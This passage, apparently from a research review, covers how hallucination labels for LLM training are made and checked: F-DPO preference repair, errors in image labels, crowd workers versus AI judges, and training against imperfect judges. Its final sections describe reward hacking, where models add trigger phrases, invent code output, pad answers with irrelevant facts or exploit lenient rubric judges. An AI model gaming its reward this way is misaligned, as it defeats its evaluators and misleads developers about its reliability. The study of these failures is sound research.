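Preference sets are closer to what a developer needs, since they already contain two answers and a choice, but the choice may favour the less accurate answer. In Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, the example is a question about the capital of Australia. A labeller might prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, tries to repair such pairs:

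1. GPT-4o-mini marks each answer with $h=0$ if it is factual and $h=1$ if it is hallucinated.
2. A language model rewrites some correct answers to include two or three plausible errors, which creates more pairs with a clear difference.
3. A program selects a balanced set of 45,000 pairs.
4. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the program swaps them.
5. Training uses a version of DPO that demands a wider gap when only the rejected answer is hallucinated.

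With the DPO score $s_\theta$ from earlier, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\beta\lambda(h_l-h_w)\big)\right]$$

After the swap, $h_l-h_w$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. F-DPO uses a $\lambda$ of 100, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, a common choice, the extra term subtracts 10 from the preferred answer's lead when the difference is 1. If that lead was 5 points, ordinary DPO has a loss of 0.007 and almost stops learning from the pair, while F-DPO has a loss of about 5 and keeps increasing the lead until it is well above 10.

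F-DPO started with about 80,000 pairs of answers from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). People had labelled only 13,930 of that dataset's 81,973 pairs. About half of those labels concerned safety, such as whether the model had refused a harmful request, and the rest came from ratings of helpfulness. GPT-4 or a reward model had labelled the other pairs. F-DPO therefore reuses mainly the prompts and answers, and takes its judgements of truth from a new AI judge. Judging both answers in every pair would cost only about $164 at GPT-5.2's price in the hate-speech study, a tenth of a cent per verdict.

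The next table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini classified as hallucinated. The first three columns of figures are for held-out prompts from the F-DPO data, and the last two are for the 805 requests in AlpacaEval.

| Model | Original | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
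| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more, which is a good reason to check old preferences before training on them. F-DPO beat the original model in six cases. Its two changes to DPO, swapping labels and adding an extra term, both helped in most models. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping labels alone lowered the hallucination rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the extra term alone lowered it to 3.2%, and the two together lowered it to 0.8%.

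The gains mostly disappear on AlpacaEval, which consists of everyday requests. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell fivefold on the held-out prompts, the largest drop of any model, but nearly doubled on AlpacaEval. One reason may be that GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores don't separate truth from safety. In an example from the paper, an answer that went along with a request to break into encrypted communications scored 1 out of 10 for factuality, and an answer that refused scored 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucinations may therefore be a rise in refusals.

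TruthfulQA provides better evidence because its answers are human-written and it doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer to 58.5% of multiple-choice questions after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. However, recognising a true answer is easier than writing one. No experiment leaves out the planted errors either, so the old pairs may account for only part of the improvement.

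A single label per answer also works badly for long text. Both of the earlier biographies of Elna Varga contain a false claim, so both would get $h=1$ and the old preference would stay the same, whichever biography it favoured. GPT-4o-mini's instructions make such ties more likely, because they count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated.

### What old image labels miss

Reusing labels also means reusing any mistakes in them. POPE takes its correct answers from human labels of 80 kinds of object in COCO images. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) had two people recheck all 500 images. Of the objects labelled as present, 9.3% weren't there, often because the labeller had mistaken one thing for another, such as a scooter for a motorcycle. Another 13.8% were unclear. Only 1.7% of the objects labelled as absent were in the picture, typically people in the background. With the corrected labels,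 the model that had ranked first of 17 fell to tenth.

These errors matter when interpreting the drop from 82.7 to 81.5 that Fact-RLHF caused on POPE, because 1.2 points is small beside an error rate of 9.3%. Sun and colleagues also report that the model's share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%, although half the correct answers are "yes". A reward model that penalizes mentions of anything missing from the captions would have this effect, by teaching the language model to deny that objects are there. General caution would also have this effect, and nobody has tested which explanation is right.

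Object labels would be safer evidence than captions for this purpose. The COCO labellers looked for all 80 kinds of object and missed few, whereas five captions contain only what five people thought worth mentioning. But the labels cover nothing outside those 80 kinds, and they are least reliable for objects that often appear together, which models are especially prone to inventing. For these objects, 2.2% of the "absent" labels were wrong and 7.3% were unclear.

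### What old preferences teach

Labellers who choose the better answer reward style as well as substance. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in four preference datasets, two labelled by people and two by GPT-4. Preferred answers were longer on average in all four datasets and contained significantly more numbers in three. A model trained on such pairs could learn to supply figures whether or not it has a basis for them.

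The researchers used these patterns as rules to label more pairs automatically. On one dataset, choosing the longer answer matched almost 70% of the human preferences, but on another it matched only 52%. Adding the new pairs improved reward models when the original dataset was small, but helped less as that dataset grew. None of the rules checks whether a statement is true, so this method is of little use against hallucination.

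Some biases in labelled data are unrelated to anyone's taste. *RM-R1* (2025) found that in about 30% of the Skywork pairs, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that never appeared in the preferred ones. A reward model can classify all of those pairs correctly using the marker alone. *RM-R1* excludes the affected pairs, which come from a source called Magpie Ultra. That source was also the weakest of the public preference sets in a later comparison by Liu and colleagues. Chaduvula and colleagues mention removing duplicates from the Skywork data but not the marker, though swapping labels and adding new pairs would have weakened the pattern.

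Old answers are also off-policy for a new model. For example, models such as GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Llama 3 generated much of the Skywork set. Captions and entailment data remain more useful because a developer can apply them to the latest model's answers.

Public data may also overlap with public tests, which makes a model look better than it is. *RM-R1* flags the RewardBench scores of the first Skywork reward models as possibly contaminated in this way. The surest protection is to write new questions about images from another collection, as Sun and colleagues did for MMHal-Bench, but that means paying people again.

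Licences also restrict reuse. Chaduvula and colleagues say they used their data for research and in line with the original licences. A company that wanted to sell the resulting model would have to check the terms of all seven datasets in the Skywork collection and of the models that wrote the answers, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

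## Whether crowd workers or AI judges label hallucinations more accurately

Most of the accuracy figures so far treat people as the standard. RLAIF-V's labels scored well because human reviewers seldom disagreed with them, and Min and colleagues measured the reliability of their fact-checkers by how often two of them agreed. But if people overlook many false statements, an AI judge that disagrees with them may be right, and AI labels could be more accurate than human ones as well as cheaper.

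### Confident answers and the errors crowd workers miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how different errors affect crowd workers' quality ratings. Language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of workers checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, contradictions of the prompt, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. Another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the quality scores on the errors, refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and contradictions of the prompt lowered it much less. A developer who trains on overall ratings therefore gets labels that depend only weakly on factual accuracy.

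The workers were paying attention. When the researchers inserted an answer to a different prompt, workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a general impression first, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

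In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Tone might change the real number of errors, so the three authors served as the experts and checked 300 answers. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instructed tone | Crowd workers | Authors |
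|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the authors did in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The two groups also ranked the tones in opposite order. The authors found the fewest errors in cautious answers, partly because those answers were shorter and claimed less, while the workers found the most errors there. Preference pairs built from the workers' labels would tend to favour the assertive answer, which was more likely to be wrong.

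Overall quality ratings were also higher for more assertive answers, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that an assertive tone causes higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models. The authors call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differ in other ways.

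The expert labels are the weakest part of the study. The experts were the study's own authors, who knew the hypothesis, and nobody checked their work. The percentages fit samples of about 60 answers per tone (24.6% would be 14 out of 57), so the difference between assertive and cautious answers could be chance. The gap between experts and workers on assertive answers is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the workers' haste. The study paid them £0.60 to check two answers, at a median of more than £13 an hour, which leaves less than three minutes for both. The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have done much of that in the time. FActScore's checkers spent about 12 minutes on one biography.

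Tone would matter less if models sounded sure only when they had reason to be. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that when a model judged political statements, the assertiveness of its explanations was only weakly related to its internal certainty. The explanations often sounded highly assertive when certainty was low.

### Errors missing from expert-labelled datasets

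Song's *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* recruited rigorously screened domain experts and compared their annotations with those of crowd workers. The workers often missed factual errors that the experts identified reliably, and tended to favour superficial qualities such as conciseness. Existing automatic metrics missed many of the same errors, so these results don't justify replacing human annotators with just any automatic method.

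Hiring experts may not be enough, though. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers checked each section of the answers for errors, and GPT-5 then did the same. Where these labellers disagreed, medical experts and certified fact-checkers separately decided whether the section contained an error.

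| Labeller | Errors found, by medical experts' decisions | Errors found, by fact-checkers' decisions | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator | 21% | 20% | 75–87% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% | 90% |

Not all the missed errors were trivial. In 35% of their initial judgements, the medical experts reported a major error.

This comparison somewhat favored GPT-5. Of the 834 disputed sections, 389 were included only because GPT-5 had flagged them, and the experts read its comments before they decided. New runs of GPT-5 and a Gemini model, which were not used to choose the sections, did worse than the original run but still found far more errors than a single annotator. The experts' decisions were also an imperfect standard, since two medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both saw and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%.

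The same method turned up omissions in MedExpert, a dataset annotated by specialists. Medical experts upheld 78% of the errors GPT-5 flagged in sections the dataset treated as correct. Some of these were outside the scope of MedExpert's labels, such as a misclassified cheese in advice on what to eat during pregnancy. Others could cause harm, including a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

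People overlook errors even when the source is in front of them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two sets of news summaries that experts had labelled against the original articles. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same summaries, and two of the paper's authors reviewed the disagreements. When both models contradicted the experts' label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one set and 87% in the other.

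The reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models reported a hallucination that the experts had missed, but in only 27 of the 40 where the experts had marked a hallucination and both models reported none. The reviewers had read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, and they tended to call a summary hallucinated if there was any sign of inconsistency.

People seem to be much better at confirming a suspected error than at noticing one. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) found that an earlier set of human annotations often missed errors. It used a model to propose candidate errors, which people then reviewed, and two reviewers agreed on 88% of 150 examples. Labellers also do well when they are given the right answer. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared answers from 17 models with verified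 answers and supporting evidence. Their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

### How accurate judges are with and without search

Planted errors allow a cleaner test, because researchers know the right label without asking people or a model. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual prompts. They then changed one to three details in one of the answers, such as a name, number or date, and left the style alone. Three non-expert annotators picked the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the pairs where they made a choice. They called 18% of pairs a tie, and counting each tie as half right would lower their score to about 72%.

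GPT-4o scored 63% with a short prompt to pick only the better answer. It scored 78% with ArenaHard, a longer prompt that has the judge write its own answer before comparing. The researchers then added a fact-checking program that splits each answer into atomic claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, searches the web for it and gives the results to the judge.

| Judge | Without fact-checking | With fact-checking |
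|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |

Better wording therefore helped nearly as much as searching the web. Giving GPT-4o search and code tools without the program's fixed steps brought no notable improvement. Both fact-checking judges scored higher than the annotators, but their lead of three or four pairs in 100 could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that a judge beats hurried non-experts. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can match them.

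*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a checker called BAFE catches errors that models make by themselves, using 786 claims from biographies. BAFE compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search if the page doesn't support it. Three people with free use of the internet checked the same claims, and BAFE agreed with their majority vote 89.3% of the time. SAFE, an earlier checker that runs five searches per claim, agreed 84.5% of the time, and FActScore agreed 70.0% of the time. FActScore agreed less often mainly because it relies on a single Wikipedia page, while the people could look anywhere.

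BAFE's figure is close to the 88% to 96% agreement between FActScore's human checkers, although the two tasks differ. BAFE cost about 7 cents per biography, one-sixtieth of what those checkers charged.

Research is harder to check than biographies. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims from long AI-written reports in their own fields. The claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers, and the researchers had planted errors in 120 of them. The specialists got 60.8% of the tests right. Rejecting every test claim would have scored 84%, so most of the specialists' mistakes must have been accepting planted errors.

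Ordinary automatic checkers did no better on these reports. Using GPT-4.1, SAFE judged 55.9% of claims correctly and VeriScore 52.5%, because both look for a short matching passage and the evidence was often spread over a whole paper. The researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, queries each document in detail and reached 83.4%, or 87.2% with GPT-5. The test favored the agent, since the specialists had revised the test labels after reading its objections. DeepFact-Eval also cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, about ten times what people charged to check a claim in a biography.

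AI judges often reject true statements, whereas crowd workers tend to accept false ones. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of short answers. It accepted 0.5% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. These rates exclude 147 of 2,000 answers that the judge first rejected but accepted on a second look. *LEMON* (2026) reports the same tendency in Qwen2.5-32B, which marked too much text as unsupported but rarely missed a clear hallucination. If judges penalise hedging, they may share the crowd workers' preference for assertive answers, even though they find more errors.

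### What agreement with people can show

Researchers usually test a judge by counting how often it agrees with people. For yes-or-no verdicts, let $h$ be the share that people get right and $j$ the share that the judge gets right. If their mistakes are independent, their rate of agreement is

$$A=hj+(1-h)(1-j)$$

Crowd workers and an AI judge agree when both are right and when both are wrong, so their agreement rate doesn't show which is more accurate. If their errors are independent, workers who are right 80% of the time agree with a judge that is right 92% of the time on about 75% of claims, and swapping the two accuracies gives the same rate. A perfect judge would agree with the 80%-accurate workers on only 80% of claims, while a judge that copied all their mistakes would agree on every claim.

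OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an automatic grader, a model with web access that looks for factual errors in answers to realistic ChatGPT prompts. To validate it, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The card doesn't state how many disagreements each side got right or who decided.

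Incomplete reference labels can make a good AI judge look very inaccurate. Before the experts settled any disputes, Cecil and Freedman had 1,339 sections on which the first-pass annotators were unanimous, and only six of those had an error label. GPT-5 flagged five of the six, but only 2% of all its flags matched an error label. Once the experts had ruled, 90% of the same flags counted as correct.

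Expert rulings on disputed claims get round the circularity. Each dispute over a yes-or-no verdict has one side in the right, so if the judge wins a share $w$ of the disputes, the gap in accuracy is

$$j-h=(1-A)(2w-1)$$

If annotators and an AI judge agree on 75% of claims, and an expert finds the judge right in 70% of the disputes, the judge is 10 percentage points more accurate. This holds whether or not their mistakes are independent, and the expert has to read only a sample of the disputed claims. Ideally the expert would have the sources and wouldn't know which side gave which verdict, a precaution that neither Cecil and Freedman nor Atasoy and colleagues took. The expert should also check some claims that both sides agree on, since both may be wrong. In the medical study, 35 planted errors got past every annotator and GPT-5.

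AI judges are sometimes wrong when they disagree with people. In *NewsBench* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims about the news that experts had called true and an AI judge had called false. In 60% of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity, such as a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Its objection was wrong in the other 40%.

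*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) finds less support for automatic labels. On general-knowledge questions, seven AI judges and several simpler methods all agreed with a human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other. This was partly because the instructions asked whether an answer was faithful to a reference, not whether it was correct. Changing that question made most judges noticeably less biased, but more capable judges were not always less biased.

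### Random errors and shared bias

A developer can avoid some mistakes by buying several labels per claim and taking the majority. This works if the labellers make mistakes at random, but not if they all get the same claims wrong, for example false ones in a confident tone. Suppose each labeller is right 80% of the time. In the last column, half of each labeller's mistakes are on claims that everyone gets wrong, and the rest are random.

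| Labellers per claim | Majority correct, all mistakes random | Majority correct, half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% |

If labellers' mistakes are random, adding more labellers keeps raising accuracy towards 100%, but mistakes they share limit it to 90%. With shared mistakes, the last six labellers more than double the price and add one percentage point.

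Majority voting catches fewer errors than a single annotator does if each annotator misses most errors. If each annotator notices one error in five, as in the medical study, and their misses are independent, a majority of three catches only 10% of errors and a majority of five only 6%. Counting a claim as false when any of three annotators objects would catch 49%, but would also produce more false alarms to review. Hosking and colleagues took the workers' most common verdict on each answer, so an error that one worker noticed and three missed did not count. Some of the difference between the workers' labels and the authors' may therefore come from the voting rule.

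AI judges also have shared biases. On programming tasks, Findeis and colleagues found that judges without tools preferred the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, perhaps because GPT-4 had written the incorrect ones and the judges were related models. A panel of models from different companies should help, which is why Google DeepMind (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade answers in its FACTS Grounding benchmark. But such models are not fully independent. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on more than 91% of the news summaries, and in 13 of the reviewed conflicts both missed a hallucination that people caught.

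People and models may label more accurately together than alone. The specialists in the *DeepFact* study first labelled claims on their own, then reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and evidence. Before this review, the specialists were wrong on 39% of the hidden tests and the agent on 27%. Both were wrong on 11%, as we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. During the review, the specialists corrected themselves on 22% of the claims and were misled by the agent on only 3%. After two more rounds with stronger agents, they were right on 90.9%, though some of that gain may come from seeing the same claims again. The three rounds of review together took about half as much expert time as the original labelling.

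That advantage depends on people forming their own view, and crowd workers can now ask a chatbot instead. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes the availability of language models as a new challenge for studies that collect written answers from crowd workers. Someone who earns £0.60 for checking two answers also has an obvious reason to paste them into a chatbot. There seem to be no reliable estimates of how common this is in hallucination labelling. Where it happens, the developer pays human prices for AI labels. A study that compares an AI judge with crowd workers is then partly comparing one model with another, which would exaggerate how often the judge agrees with people.

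A crowd worker who secretly copies a chatbot's verdicts may be harder to spot than a careless one, because the copied work can look attentive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers, largely because of inattention. Open use of AI is easier to manage. Skywork-Reward-V2's annotators, for example, had AI assistants but still had to run searches to check facts.

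## Whether cheap labels hold up when a model is trained against them

Accuracy tests check a labeller on a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers change during training. When the labeller accepts a false statement, training makes the model more likely to write similar ones. A labeller that matches crowd workers on ordinary answers may therefore fail on answers from a model trained against it for hundreds of steps. The risk is greater if the labeller's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

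### Random mistakes

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, analyse a labeller that gives each answer 1 if it looks correct and 0 if it doesn't. Its false-positive rate, $\rho_0$, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Its false-negative rate, $\rho_1$, is the share of right answers it rejects. If the same two rates apply to all answers, a right answer earns $1-\rho_1$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho_0$. When a share $q$ of the model's answers are right, the average observed reward is

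$$a=q(1-\rho_1)+(1-q)\rho_0$$

Suppose half the answers are right, $\rho_0$ is 20% and $\rho_1$ is 10%. The labeller accepts 45 of the 50 right answers in every hundred and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so the observed rate is 55%. Solving for $q$ recovers the true rate:

$$q=\frac{a-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}=\frac{0.55-0.20}{0.70}=0.50$$

The same formula can correct individual labels by giving an accepted answer 1.14 instead of 1 and a rejected answer −0.29 instead of 0. Neither number is right for any particular answer, but the errors cancel over many answers.

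Random mistakes do limited harm even without the correction. Right answers still receive 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, most of them in mathematics and code. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

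### Mistakes that a model can exploit

The correction fails when the labeller's error rate depends on something the model controls. Suppose that a tenth of the wrong answers cite an invented reference and the labeller accepts all of them, while it accepts one in nine of the other wrong answers. Its false-positive rate is still 20%, so a test before training would show nothing unusual. But an invented reference guarantees a reward. If the model learns to add one whenever it would otherwise be wrong, the false-positive rate rises to 100%. If only 40% of the model's answers are right, the labeller then accepts 96% of them all, and the formula with the old rates gives an accuracy of 109%.

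Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover this case. They did test a reward that wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training on a corrected reward raised a small model's average on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 31.9%, while training on the uncorrected reward lowered it to 17.6%. However, 20% of wrong answers were accepted in every format, so the model couldn't get more of them accepted by changing format.

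In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task on which a program can check every answer exactly. They deliberately made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with an unaltered checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" guaranteed a reward, and 0.6% when "python" did. The model rewarded for "Certainly" added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its output.

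The damage depended largely on how often the pattern appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. The checker's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. When a checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, the model improved only up to a certain point. When the researchers halved the accepted range by allowing near misses on only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

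False rejections were much less dangerous, because a model gets no reward for triggering them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic.

Real AI judges have weaknesses like the planted ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and few of the studies concerned factual claims.

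### Higher factuality scores without better answers

The clearest evidence on factuality comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a different group from the one behind the binary retrieval-augmented reward. They used VeriScore, which checks each claim against web search results, as the reward in reinforcement learning. They describe two ways a model can raise its score without becoming more reliable. It can say less, since one correct fact is easier to produce than 50, or it can change the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model said he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

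Their remedy is a reward with three parts:

$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,B$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $S$ is the number that the search results support. $B$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first part is close to precision, but the extra 1 in the denominator already lowers the score of very short answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.5 on this part, while an answer with 50 out of 50 claims supported scores 0.98. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count.

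They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks. In the last column, GPT-4o compares each model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
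| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

A developer who looked only at the factuality scores would choose the reward that combines precision and detail, which produced the least popular answers. When Chen and colleagues read those answers, they found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both scores. Adding relevance to that reward lowered precision by about seven points and made the answers slightly more popular than the original model's. Their main model gives detail no weight, so its reward uses only precision and relevance.

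The relevance term is also too small to rule out digressions, since it adds at most 0.1. A relevant answer with 10 supported claims out of 12 scores 0.77, or 0.87 if the judge prefers it, while a digression of 30 correct facts about immigration law scores 0.97 even if the judge doesn't prefer it.

DPO was no safer than reinforcement learning in this experiment. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons. The researchers had tried to prevent shortening by using only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%.

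VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test scores here, although different models did the checking. The researchers skipped human checks because of the cost, citing the estimate of $4 per answer. Amatya and colleagues retrained the method for a tenth as long and had a model pick out claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies, and the reward rose with their number. This short run shows that irrelevant claims raise the reward, but not that the reward caused them, because they were about as common in the long answers of the other methods.

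Wang and colleagues tried a similar three-part reward, but replaced precision with an all-or-nothing test of whether every factual sentence had support. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 49.6%. But the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.9, and coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 36.4% to 22.3%. Small bonuses for detail and relevance evidently don't stop a model from leaving out information when the factuality term is that strict.

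### Weak and strong judges with a checklist

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a judge considers met. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers separately, and its grades were not used in training.

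Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject. Counting only new acceptances excludes mistakes the judge already made about the original model, so the rate focuses on what the model is currently learning. The rate is conservative because a criterion doesn't count toward it if even one panel member accepts that criterion.

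| Judge in training | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, but by the end of training nearly two-thirds of the new credit it gave in medicine was undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

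The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but they were of the same kinds, in almost the same proportions. Both judges gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, hinted at a required point without stating it, or gave a related idea in place of the required one. For example, if a criterion required an answer to name a drug's main side effect and say when to call a doctor, either judge might accept an answer that only named the side effect.

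The second problem lay in the rubrics, so even a perfect judge would not have solved it. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more false claims than the original model's.

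### Reward models fitted to human labels

None of this by itself favours human labels. People can't score every answer during reinforcement learning, so their labels normally reach the model through a reward model, which is also a cheap imitation of the labeller the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that training eventually over-optimises learned reward models too. Plain RLHF on Sun and colleagues' human comparisons, for instance, made answers longer but didn't improve results on their hallucination benchmark.

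Even a reward model that copied crowd workers perfectly would share their tendency to miss errors in assertive answers, which a model could exploit during training. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers reported factual errors in 2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 25%. An assertive tone is easy for a model to produce and already common before training. If it also accompanies more errors, as it did in that small sample, it resembles the patterns that did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

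### Stronger judges and panels of judges

The most obvious remedy is to replace a weak judge with a more accurate one, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results support this. So does a study in Gupta and Joshi's review, in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. But the gain from a more accurate judge can be small. In another study, a checker that was far more accurate on fixed answers raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

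Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42, but a new search found other tricks that worked on the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Judges that reason before deciding can also be fooled. Training against them produced answers that fooled the stronger judge in the final evaluation too, which makes this kind of exploitation hard to notice.

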